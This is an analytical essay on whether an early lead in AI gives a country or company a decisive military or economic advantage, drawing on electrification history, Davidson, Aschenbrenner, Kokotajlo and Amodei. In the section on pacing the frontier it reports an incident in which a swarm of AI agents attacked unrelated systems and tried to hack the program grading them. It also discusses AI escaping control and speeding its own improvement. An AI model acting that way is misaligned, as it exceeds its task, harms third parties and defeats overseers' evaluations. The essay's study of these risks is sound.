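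Manufacturers had good reasons to wait. According to *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999), scrapping a steam-powered factory that still worked didn't pay. Many owners added electric motors to their existing equipment. They then had to pay for two systems, which helps explain why output per unit of capital fell for so long. Electricity became much cheaper only after about 1914 to 1917, as regional utilities built large power stations. To get the full benefit of unit drive, a firm usually needed a new single-storey building, many of which went up during the investment boom of the 1920s. Architects and engineers also had to learn, one site at a time, how to design such factories.

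Changes in the labor market also contributed to the boom in productivity. Mass immigration from Europe ended during the First World War, and by the early 1920s industrial workers' hourly wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to other prices, than ten years earlier. Employers became more selective about hiring and tried harder to keep their workers. David found that growth in electric motor capacity accounted statistically for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity.

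Britain electrified later than the United States, but faster. It built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones. David and Wright see this as the usual advantage of a follower, which can adopt a finished technology without repeating the leader's mistakes. But total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937, compared with more than 5% in the United States during the 1920s. David and Wright think education was one reason for the gap. American high schools produced workers who could easily learn new routines, while Britain let its apprenticeships decline without replacing them.

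This comparison supports Ding's emphasis on skills, but it weakens the case for measuring the race by adoption rates, as China's plan does, because two countries can use a technology equally widely and gain very different amounts from it. The United States both pioneered large-scale electric power and gained the most from it, so this is also not a case of an inventor losing to a better user.

### AI as a normal technology

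In *AI as Normal Technology*, originally an essay from April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to follow a similar path. Thompson (2026) explains in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that they put AI in the same class as electricity, the car and the internet, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant.

Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes the four steps in Kapoor and Narayanan's account. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people choose to use the products, and organisations then change their processes, rules and structures to suit them. Narayanan's slides on the same thesis give large language models as an example of an invention and an AI code editor as an example of a product. The later steps depend on the earlier ones, but developers also learn from real users what to improve. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore expect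 the economic effects to take decades, even if progress in the laboratory is fast.

In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan restated the argument as a series of "speed limits" on how quickly a new ability has economic effects, including the need to build products, change how organisations work and deal with regulation. Reliability is another obstacle. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper they wrote with several colleagues, which proposes measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy because reliability has lagged behind. The difference matters most in long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it will finish a 20-step task without error only 82% of the time, so a company would still have to pay someone to check the work.

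Kapoor and Narayanan don't apply the speed limits to misuse. An attacker can use a new model without persuading a legal department or retraining any staff. This exception matters in a contest between states, because an intelligence agency might be able to use a model for hacking long before the country's hospitals could use it.

The thesis is hard to test with any single model. On their blog, AI as Normal Technology, the two wrote that it was strange for people to adopt their view because GPT-5 had disappointed them. They asked how good people's original evidence about the course of AI could have been if one product could change their minds. The same reasoning applies to an impressive release like GPT-6 Astra. The relevant evidence is how long organisations take to change once they have a good model.

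Some critics accept that AI's effects will be gradual but don't think this makes it a normal technology. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens argues that Kapoor and Narayanan move too easily from gradual effects to the conclusion that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. This objection is fair, because a technology that took 20 years to replace human thinking would still have very little in common with earlier ones such as the electric motor.

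### How fast AI is spreading

AI sales are growing far faster than electrification did. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from almost nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. He guessed that growth would slow somewhat in 2026. At the growth rate of the third quarter of 2026, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year.

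American factories took ten years, from 1899 to 1909, to increase their electric motor capacity about tenfold. Dollars and horsepower aren't directly comparable, and Anthropic may have taken some of its customers from other AI companies. But the difference is so large that it would be surprising if firms took four or five decades to start using AI.

A technology can be widely used before most of its productivity gains arrive, however. In 1919, more than half of American factory power was already electric, but most of the gain in productivity was still to come. Revenue from AI measures what customers spend on it, including on experiments that fail, rather than how much more they produce.

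People's own impressions are not a reliable measure of how much AI helps them. Patel cited a 2025 study in which experienced developers used AI on code they already knew well. They thought it made them more productive, but it made them about 20% less productive. Amodei replied that the gains inside Anthropic are unambiguous, and that a company under so much commercial pressure has no time to fool itself. The models have improved enormously since that study, so the 20% figure is a poor guide to current tools, but the study is still a good reason to be careful with surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

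The wider economy had not changed much by the spring of 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan note that Thompson agreed with them on this, though he disagrees with them about AI's dangers. Growth in US gross domestic product (GDP) had been average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate. These figures are only indirect evidence about the use of AI. Building a data centre raises GDP whether or not it makes anyone more productive. Output per hour worked is closer to what Ding's theory is about, but electricity had little visible effect on it for decades, and then it rose very quickly.

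### Whether AI could install itself

An AI agent might be able to redesign an office to make use of AI, which an electric motor couldn't do for a factory. Patel suspects that people blame slow diffusion when the models just can't do the job yet. Companies hire people all the time, he says, and pay workers more than $50 trillion a year worldwide, even though hiring is slow and risky. AI should be easier to take on, because a model can read all of a company's messages and documents in minutes, and once one copy works well, the company can add as many more as it likes.

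Patel's experience fits this. He has tried for years to use models for jobs such as picking the best clips from a transcript, but he still hires people. The models do perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job, and he can't train them over several months as he would an employee. If their inability to learn on the job is the main obstacle, diffusion could speed up suddenly once they can. Amodei thinks AI companies may well solve this problem within a year or two, and that much of the economic value doesn't depend on solving it.

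There is some evidence that agents can take on large projects. In May 2026, Google announced that a team of its agents had built an operating system for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues criticised the announcement because Google had not released the code or the thousands of lines of instructions, and had not checked whether the agents had copied existing software. They still concluded that it added to growing evidence that agents can work for very long periods, with little or no help, on certain kinds of task. An operating system is an easier case than a hospital, though, because agents can test software themselves and don't need doctors or regulators to agree.

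Amodei takes a middle position, in which AI spreads "extremely fast, but not instant". He describes fast exponential growth in what the models can do, followed by fast exponential growth in their use in the economy. He expects that use to grow much faster than it did for any earlier technology. But even a "country of geniuses in a data center", his term for huge numbers of AI workers as capable as Nobel Prize winners, would take time to sell. He thinks revenue might then grow three- to tenfold a year. He thinks AI could take one or two years after such a system exists to bring in trillions of dollars, or possibly as long as five, though he doubts it.

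Amodei's main example is medicine. AI might discover a cure very quickly, but someone would still have to manufacture the drug, get it through regulation and deliver it to patients. Covid vaccines took about a year and a half to reach everyone, and the world still hasn't eradicated polio after decades of vaccination. Amodei runs a company that benefits when investors expect rapid growth, so his upper figures deserve some scepticism. His account of the delays is more convincing because he is describing delays in selling his own product.

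### If no reorganisation were needed

If a model could do a remote worker's whole job from the first day, with the same software and manager, adopting it would be like replacing a factory's steam engine with an electric motor and leaving the shafts in place. Factories gained little from that step because energy was at most about 3% of the cost of a product. Wages are a far larger cost for most businesses, so a simple replacement could produce large gains at once, and any reorganisation would add to them.

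Much of the case for the diffusion view would then no longer hold. The lags of four or five decades would not be a guide to AI, because they came mostly from the time it took to rebuild factories and train people. A large supply of ordinary engineers, the advantage Ding values most, would matter less if a company could rent AI engineers by the hour from a data centre. Chips and electricity would limit how many AI workers a country could run, and so how much it could use AI. A lead in capability or hardware could become an economic lead within a few years.

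They could still argue that much of the economy would move slowly. Remote workers can't lay bricks or nurse patients, and a government can refuse to let AI approve medicines. They could also point out that a follower with a similar model could put it to work just as quickly. How much the first country gained would then depend on how long it alone had such a model and what it could do in that time that others could not undo.

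## The view that the first mover gains a decisive advantage

Some people think that if the first mover were the only owner of AGI for even a few months or years, rivals could never catch up. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages great enough to let a project or country "achieve complete world domination".

Mateusz, writing for the research organisation Convergence Analysis, distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage from smaller ones. A country might be sure of winning any war but only with heavy losses, or it might get better terms in every negotiation without being able to dictate them. These advantages would be valuable but would fall short of world domination. Bostrom's definition concerns what the leader could do, so a country could have a decisive strategic advantage for years and never use it.

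### The argument step by step

1. One developer or country reaches AGI before the others.
2. It puts its AI to work on research, including research into better AI, which then goes much faster.
3. Its lead grows before its rivals can catch up.
4. The larger lead gives it power that its rivals have no answer to.
5. It uses that power.

The argument depends on all five steps. Someone who gives each step a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, should give the whole sequence about 59%. At 70% each, the figure is about 17%. Two people who disagree fairly mildly about every step can therefore disagree a great deal about what is at stake in the race.

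In this argument, a short head start matters because AGI speeds up research. Suppose the leader reaches AGI six months before the follower, and its research then runs ten times as fast. By the time the follower reaches AGI, the leader has done research that would have taken five years at the old pace. If the follower's research then speeds up tenfold as well, it stays six months behind, but those six months are now equal to five years of progress at the old pace. With a fiftyfold speed-up, they are equal to 25 years.

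This arithmetic assumes that the follower can't copy the leader's work and that all research speeds up equally, but neither is likely to be quite true. If a new kind of drone needs a factory that takes two years to build, having a million more engineers may not help much.

### Aschenbrenner on military dominance

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the best-known case for a decisive military advantage in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers, each much smarter than the smartest human, working on weapons day and night. They might make a century of military progress in less than a decade.

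Aschenbrenner's main evidence is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, and the American-led coalition had no real advantage in troop or tank numbers. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies such as sensors, guided weapons and early stealth aircraft. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

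These figures are roughly consistent. A century of progress in a decade is a tenfold speed-up, so a lead of two or three years would equal 20 or 30 years of progress at the old rate. Aschenbrenner also thinks a lead of a few months might be enough, but that would require either much faster research or a weapon that works almost at once. He suggests hacking that shuts down the other side's armed forces. He also expects the leader to be able to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could launch them, which is probably his most disputed claim.

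The coalition in the 1991 Gulf War already had its aircraft and tanks, and its crews had trained on them for years. A country whose AI had just designed weapons decades ahead of today's would still have to build them. Aschenbrenner argues that robots would also automate industry, and that robot factories could produce billions of drones. He may be right, but the country would then have to automate its industry before its rivals caught up.

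Winning a war quickly also doesn't guarantee control of the country afterwards. Mateusz cites the American wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan, and a later one in Iraq, as cases where a far stronger country failed to get the political result it wanted. Mateusz's more extreme example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose inhabitants have Stone Age technology and have driven away everyone who tried to make contact. This is weaker evidence, because outsiders have had little to gain there and have not been willing to hurt the islanders, but it does show that the outcome depends heavily on what the stronger side is prepared to do.

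### Kokotajlo on gradual progress

Many people associate Bostrom's idea with a sudden leap, in which one project's AI improves itself so quickly that the rest of the world hardly has time to notice. A common objection is that technology usually improves bit by bit, with several competitors close together and none far enough ahead to dominate.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, answered this objection in a 2019 essay, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. He assumed for the sake of argument that AI would change the world in the same gradual way as the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. An army from 1900 would have had a big advantage over one from 1870, even though no single invention in between changed everything. At the faster pace, a 30-year gap between two industrialising countries would shrink to between four months and three years.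 Gaps of a few months between AI developers are common, so one of them could gain a similar advantage without a sudden leap.

Kokotajlo's argument is weakest where it assumes that these gaps would stay as long as they are now while everything else sped up. Followers could also use AI to copy the leader faster. If copying sped up as much as research did, a one-year lead would shrink to a few weeks and give the leader no more advantage than a one-year lead does today. The argument works only if research speeds up more than copying does. A leader could make this more likely by keeping its own results secret while still reading everyone else's.

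### Amodei on a stronger hand

Dario Amodei makes a weaker claim. In his February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said there may be a critical window in which AI gives one country or coalition a large advantage in national security. He wants democracies to have the stronger bargaining position when countries negotiate the rules for a world with powerful AI, but he didn't say that the leader should simply take charge. *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, published by his company, Anthropic, similarly argues that democracies must lead in AI and can shape the rules and norms that govern it.

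This version of the view depends on the first mover's rules outlasting its lead, because a follower that has caught up can ask for new terms. It doesn't require a permanent lead or an unbeatable weapon.

Amodei has made much stronger claims about what China would gain. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes a passage from September 2026 in which he wrote that Chinese projects with a lead would be "in a position to militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. The same technology would presumably give democracies the same power, so the difference must lie mostly in what he expects each side to do with it.

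### A year ahead, and then what?

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the writer Gwern Branwen asks supporters of the race what the winner would do with its millions of AGIs before a rival caught up. He accepts that the United States could well reach AGI a year or two before China. But he argues that its success would prove to everyone that AGI is possible and reveal a good deal about how to build it. China would then declare a national emergency and perhaps have its own AGI a year later.

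The winner could try to stop its rivals by force. Branwen's examples include a huge hacking campaign against Chinese AI projects and air strikes on the Chinese mainland. The weapons would have to be ready within the year, and a government would have to be willing to attack a nuclear power that hadn't attacked it. A company that reached AGI first would have no authority to order such an attack.

The United States faced a similar choice between 1945 and 1949, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. Branwen mentions the mathematician John von Neumann's proposal to bomb Moscow, which might in theory have preserved America's nuclear supremacy but "was never going to happen". The United States let its monopoly end without attacking. Aschenbrenner could reply that superintelligence would let the leader destroy a rival's armed forces with few casualties of its own, which would make an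 attack easier to order. But disarming a country with so few losses takes a far bigger lead than damaging it.

Amodei has suggested something less drastic. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he wants democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside" and to use better AI to win the information war. This might weaken a rival government, but it wouldn't obviously stop its engineers from finishing their own AGI.

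The winner could also bargain. It could license its AI to China, or follow what Amodei called an "entente strategy" in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Under this strategy, as Mateusz explains, a coalition of democracies would gain military superiority and then share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. But a rival will accept an offer only if it is better than waiting. A country that expects to have its own AGI within a year can wait, so the winner would have to convince it that the lead would last.

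Aschenbrenner cites nuclear non-proliferation as a precedent for such a deal. The United States helped other countries with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for limits on the spread of weapons. But it never got its main rival, the Soviet Union, to give up nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had been a nuclear power for almost 20 years when countries began signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, and it helped write the treaty, so the two strongest powers were setting rules for everyone else.

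Selling the technology takes the least effort. In Branwen's version, the winner does nothing special and enjoys economic growth of more than 10% for a year, until China starts using its own AGI. This seems the most likely outcome if governments reach AGI without a plan, because nobody has to approve an attack or negotiate a treaty. The view that intelligence will be sold as a utility would then be right about what the winner gets, even if the winner could briefly have taken much more. It would be wrong if a year of very fast growth put the winner too far ahead for anyone to catch up, even without force.

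### Spending the lead on safety

A leader can also use its head start to slow down. Aschenbrenner suggests that the United States might delay for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly speeds up its own development, to check that it could still trust and control its systems. If it started with a two-year lead, it would still be 18 months ahead afterwards, but a two-month lead would be too short for such a delay.

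In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposes something like this for the whole industry. He gives two reasons for acting now. The first is that AI has been improving far faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build its successors. The second is an incident that alarmed him, involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them.

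Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it with the same sort of access as employees. Anthropic has committed to doing this regardless of what the others decide. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, to the extent that they can verify compliance. He doesn't want companies to stop training models.

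Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. But he also argues, as Bauschard reports, that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, and Anthropic says Chinese laboratories are "not far behind" on model intelligence. By his reasoning, democracies probably can't slow down by a year or two unless China slows down too or their lead grows. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he tries to achieve both by supporting safety talks with China and continued controls on chip exports.

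The November essay also calls for laws that include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. These limits would restrain the process that is supposed to turn a short lead into a decisive one. Amodei still insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first, so he wants democracies to stay ahead without going as fast as they can.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for common limits that developers would not cross until they could better understand and monitor AI. Altman endorsed the idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, but Pachocki didn't say where the first limit should be or when it would take effect.

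OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, calls for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could rise as safety methods improve. It also says developers should have to show that their safeguards are good enough before they pass each new threshold of ability.

OpenAI wants to define the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model that gives the correct next piece a probability of one in eight every time has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. The result depends on the text used, so companies would have to agree on a test as well as a limit.

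If every developer has to wait at the same threshold, the leader's margin shrinks because those behind can keep going until they reach it. A company that expected its lead to become decisive would be unlikely to propose such a wait. OpenAI says it wants many companies to succeed, "rather than a race in which one company should emerge as the sole winner". Altman had already written in September that no single laboratory or country should gain outsized power, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

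OpenAI says it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September for safety work, at "a real competitive cost", so it has some self-interest in wanting its rivals to pause too. But the pause is also an example of a leading developer voluntarily giving up some of its lead.

Donald Trump opposes slowing down AI development, arguing that the United States must not lose its lead because "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). That phrase leaves open what the winner gets.

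A leader can't use the same months for both safety and domination. If it spends six months of a nine-month lead on safety, it has three left for anything else. Branwen's challenge then applies again when the rival reaches AGI, although both sides might have safer systems by then.

### From a better model to domination

Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei never shows how a lead in AI would let China dominate democracies. Even with a better model, he argues, someone has to obtain the minerals, build the factories, train the engineers and get the drones to the battlefield. Either country could also lose its lead when the next model is released.

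Bauschard would be more worried if China could attack American weapons and infrastructure through their computer systems, and the United States could neither stop the attacks nor recover from them. That would be a serious advantage regardless of which country's models scored highest on benchmarks. He therefore wants anyone who warns about a Chinese lead to say what China could do with it and whether American countermeasures would fail.

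Aschenbrenner answers this better than Amodei does. He is writing about superintelligence, and he describes several ways it might defeat an army. Hacking is the most convincing because it needs no minerals or new factories. In his September essay, Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one in the Hugging Face incident could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If he is even roughly right, AI could soon do enormous harm through software alone.

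That answers the complaint that nobody has described a mechanism, but it isn't evidence that the mechanism would be decisive. An attacker could damage the internet without gaining control of a country, and the victim would have AI to defend itself with. Supporters of the race can also argue that permanent domination is worth guarding against even if the chance of it is small. This is a good reason to take the possibility seriously, but the same argument would justify paying attention to the dangers of the race itself. For example, Bauschard cites a warning that China might attack Taiwan or American interests if it thought American companies were close to AGI.

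Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI could escape human control and then assuming that it would obey the Chinese government. This is a little unfair, because Amodei says that Chinese projects would face that risk and could dominate democracies only if they avoided it. But the whole argument does assume that the leader will control its AI. The leader can't use its advantage otherwise, and the faster it races, the less time it has to ensure that control.

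### What evidence could settle

Researchers can already collect evidence on how far apart the leading developers are, how much AI speeds up research and how quickly rivals catch up. The case for a growing lead gets weaker if followers keep matching new models within a few months even as AI does more of the research, and stronger if the gaps start to widen.

Whether a larger lead would give the winner irresistible power is also an empirical question, but much harder to test. Researchers can set AI attackers against AI defenders on a simulated network, but they can't run a similar test of whether one country could destroy all of another's nuclear submarines at once. A government that believed it could do this would have strong reasons to keep it secret.

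Whether the leader would use its power depends on who is in charge. The United States held back when it had a nuclear monopoly, but that is only one case, and a different president might have chosen differently.

Other disagreements are about values and policy. Mateusz separates the claim that the United States could gain a decisive advantage from the claims that gaining it would be good and that racing is the best way to protect American values. Someone could accept the first claim and still oppose the race, because China's reaction might leave the United States worse off than if neither country had raced.

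## The view that the leader outgrows everyone else

A country might dominate the others without attacking any of them if its economy became far bigger than all of theirs put together. Tom Davidson explores this in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He starts from Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage but looks for a peaceful route to it, through what RAND calls a decisive economic advantage. He describes the essay as speculative and leaves aside whether other countries would go to war to stop the leader.

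### Why size could start to matter

When two economies grow at the same exponential rate, their relative size stays the same. Suppose one produces 60 units a year, the other produces 40, and both grow by 3% a year. After 30 years, they produce about 146 and 97 units a year, so the larger one still produces 60% of the total.

Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do all physical as well as cognitive work. Today, a country that gets richer can build more machines, but it can't quickly produce more people to work with them. With capable robots, it could use its extra output to build more robots, which would add to its labour and produce still more output. The growth rate would then keep rising, which economists call superexponential growth.

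Davidson illustrates this with an equation:

Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t)

Y0 is a country's initial output, Y(t) is its output t years later, and k is a constant that links size to growth. The equation follows from assuming that an economy's growth rate at any moment is k × Y, so an economy twice as big grows twice as fast. Output then rises at a rate of k × Y² a year, which means that 1/Y falls by k every year. After t years, 1/Y is 1/Y0 − kt, and taking the reciprocal gives the equation.

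If k is 0.0005, the economy of 60 starts out growing at 3% a year and the economy of 40 at 2%.

| Year | Larger economy | Its growth rate | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60 | 3% | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 86 | 4.3% | 50 | 63% |
| 20 | 150 | 7.5% | 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 30% | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 300% | 118 | 98% |

Most of the change comes at the end. The larger economy gains only nine percentage points in the first 20 years, then another 29 in the next 13. Four months later, the equation stops working because its denominator reaches zero, which makes output infinite. A real economy would run short of energy, materials or something else before then.

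The argument also works if output stays finite. In the example, the smaller economy reaches 60 after about 17 years and then follows the larger one's path, always 17 years behind. In Davidson's more modest version, the leader's economy is 50% bigger than its rival's, which puts it 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of about 3%. If both countries stay on the same path until output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times as big as its rival's. Kokotajlo's comparison of armies from 1870 and 1900 relies on the same idea, that a fixed delay leaves the follower further behind as everything speeds up.

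### Trade

The equation treats each country as isolated, but countries trade. If the two economies in the example traded so freely that they worked as one, their combined economy of 100 would initially grow at 5% a year, and their shares would stay at 60% and 40%.

The outcome then depends on the size of the trading bloc. The United States produces about 25% of the world's output. If it stopped trading, the countries producing the other 75% could keep trading with each other, and by Davidson's equation they would grow three times as fast as the United States. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else. Once it has that much, it can also refuse any deal that would make it lose the lead.

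Davidson thinks AI could raise the United States' share of world output above half. He notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. American output is now about a third of the rest of the world's, so an eightfold rise in that ratio would make it 8 to 3 and give the United States 73% of world output. The same rise would give China, which now produces about 20%, two-thirds.

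The comparison favors this view because those 400 years begin long before the Industrial Revolution. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated Britain's share of world output at 2.9% in 1700 and 9% in 1870. Applying that roughly threefold rise to the United States would give it only about half of world output. Britain also conquered an empire during this time, so it is a poor example of a country that grew without attacking others.

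An alliance would need less growth than a single country to dominate world output. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together already produce just over half of it.

### Foreign suppliers

No country makes everything it needs. The Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the most advanced chips, and if the United States cut itself off from the world, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could build more of those machines.

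Davidson replies that the damage might not last long. Suppose a sudden split cut every country's output to a third. A country that produced more than half of world output before the split would still do so afterwards. If its economy doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. It might not have to go through with the split, because it could use the threat to bargain for better terms. Or it could withdraw from trade gradually, which Davidson thinks is especially plausible.

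This reply works only if the split hurts both sides about equally. The leader might depend on foreign machines that take years to copy, while other countries could replace its AI with a slightly worse model from someone else. The leader would then lose more than they would, so its threat would not be very convincing.

### Copying and the German factories

Davidson thinks the most convincing objection is that followers can learn from what the leader has already done, while the leader has to make new discoveries. This is partly why Japan and China grew so much faster than the United States for long periods. Britain, Davidson's example of how far a leader's share can rise, didn't keep its lead. Broadberry writes in *British Economic Growth and Development* that other countries had begun to emulate Britain's Industrial Revolution by the late nineteenth century.

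To prevent copying, a government would have to do much more than catch spies, because rivals can also distil the leader's AI models, buy one of its robots and take it apart, or even learn from its announcements. Davidson says OpenAI made systems like its reasoning model o1 much easier to reproduce when it introduced o1 with a graph of how the model's performance improved with more computing.

The leader's own companies would also want to sell to foreigners. Suppose American companies have superintelligent AI that can design excellent robots. Most of the world's factories, manual workers and raw materials are outside the United States, so those companies could make a lot of money by selling their AI's services to manufacturers in, say, Germany. The AI tells German workers how to build the first robots with the machines they already have. Those robots build better ones nearby, so the new industry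 grows in Germany. Davidson therefore expects most manufacturing after AGI to happen outside the United States by default, even if American companies are far ahead in AI.

How much Germany gains depends partly on how many American companies sell AI. A monopolist could charge enough to keep most of the profit, but if several companies compete, the German manufacturers might keep most of it. If Amodei is right that AI will have three or four suppliers, it will be harder for the United States to outgrow everyone else.

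The American government could ban such sales, but that would make the country poorer in the short run and might send customers to Chinese AI companies. Davidson doubts that Americans would want to exclude other democracies and make everyone poorer, themselves included. He thinks a government might do so if a small group had seized power in a coup. The United States and its allies might also exclude authoritarian countries to outgrow them, and their controls on exports of AI chips are already a step in that direction.

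### A dangerous precedent

If 100 people each controlled 1% of the world's output, 51 of them could form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of those 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone invited to join the first bloc could foresee this and might prefer that no bloc form.

Davidson thinks a shared ideology, such as a commitment to democracy, could hold a bloc together. AI might also help its members make promises they couldn't later break. The risk of a split would mostly disappear if a single country outgrew the rest of the world, because its government could stop half the economy from breaking away.

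The last reply is the strongest, but an alliance couldn't use it. If the European Union left the group of allies that Davidson describes, the group's share of world output would fall from just over 50% to about 35%. European governments could therefore ask for a lot in return for staying, including access to the technology that the group was trying to keep to itself.

### Resources in space

A country that outgrew everyone else might still lose its lead. Once it had discovered nearly every possible technology, its growth would slow, and the others could catch up. Davidson's second argument is that the leader could prevent this by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest of the solar system would have far more energy than everyone on Earth combined.

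A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of these resources, since its rivals would see the danger and claim their own share. Davidson thinks the first to arrive might be able to take nearly everything, but he leaves the question open. Even a proportional share could make a lead permanent. If the United States produced 90% of the world's output and took 90% of the solar system's energy, other countries could copy all its technology and still never catch up.

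The leader's growth is no longer obviously peaceful if it tries to take most of the sun's energy. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming territory in space, and other governments would probably treat the attempt as a threat.

### Whether one company could do it

In an appendix, Davidson asks whether a single company could outgrow the world. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's compute. AI would by then do nearly all cognitive work, so the company would control nearly all of that work. It would also need more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories and machines, before a rival developed similar AI.

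Davidson puts the world's physical capital at about $400 trillion. Suppose the company acquires $1 trillion of it and has nine months left before its monopoly ends. If its robots and factories can build copies of themselves every month, its capital doubles nine times, to $512 trillion. If doubling takes a year, which is Davidson's estimate for the period just after AGI, its capital grows to only about $1.7 trillion.

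He later added that the calculation should start after AI had finished rapidly improving its own software, when it would be much more capable and might achieve faster doubling. A company would also find it easier than a country to refuse sales that helped its rivals. But its government would have very strong reasons to intervene, because so much industry could produce many weapons. Davidson considers the scenario plausible but unlikely.

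### Whether a few months would be enough

Kokotajlo replied that outgrowing the world could be much easier than Davidson thinks. Even a small country could do it with a head start of years, and perhaps of months, if nobody attacked or blockaded it. If the leader's AI makes progress 100 times faster than normal, a product that human engineers take a year to copy will be the equivalent of a century out of date by the time they finish. Spying would also get harder, because AI would do the secret work, leaving no employees to bribe.

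Davidson objected that followers could use AI to copy the leader faster, an objection that also applies to Kokotajlo's 2019 essay. Kokotajlo agreed that followers could keep up if their AI were as good as the leader's, but he was describing a period when it wasn't. Davidson then accepted that in a very fast intelligence explosion, a six-month lead might be as big an advantage as having 1,000 times as many researchers, all of them smarter and thinking four times as fast. But he expects this burst of software progress to run out eventually, and followers would then get AI about as good as the leader's. They might catch up if building robots and factories still had years to go.

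The two therefore disagree mainly about how fast factories can multiply. Kokotajlo thinks the leader could account for more than half of the world's useful output before its rivals closed a six-month gap. Davidson isn't sure that robots and factories would double in under three months so early on. He also points out that a company like ASML could refuse bad terms from the leader, wait six months and deal with the follower.

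Even if Kokotajlo is right about growth, a huge economy doesn't guarantee domination. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times that of North Korea. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and the United States can't dominate either.

### Whether growth would accelerate

Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a survey of 69 economists conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. The median economist expected annual US growth of about 2.5%. When asked to imagine that by 2030 AI would outperform all humans at many tasks and robots would do nearly all industrial work faster than people, the median economist forecast growth of just 3.5% for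 2050. The economists expected companies to adapt slowly, as they did to electricity, and many doubted that a rich country could sustain growth above 10%, because none ever has.

The second forecast is surprisingly low. If robots can do nearly all industrial work, a country can build more workers, which is what Davidson's argument requires. The economists gave this scenario only a 14% chance, so many may not have thought about it for long, and they answered before most of 2026's progress in AI. Opinion may have shifted since. HeadTopics' *Economistas revisan proyecciones de crecimiento por inteligencia artificial* describes much less scepticism about very fast growth at a recent conference at Brown University, though it gives few details.

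Some economists expect enormous progress in AI but doubt that growth will explode. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, say that annual growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5% a more reasonable baseline, which would double the economy in 14 to 18 years. They are responding to predictions such as Amodei's 10 to 15% and Aschenbrenner's 30% or more.

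The most detailed case for slow acceleration comes from Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, whose preliminary figures may change. They argue that "weak links" hold the economy back, because tasks depend on one another. However good the software for designing a building gets, an electrician still has to wire it. Suppose AI could do some tasks in unlimited amounts at no cost. Total output would be multiplied by:

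(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

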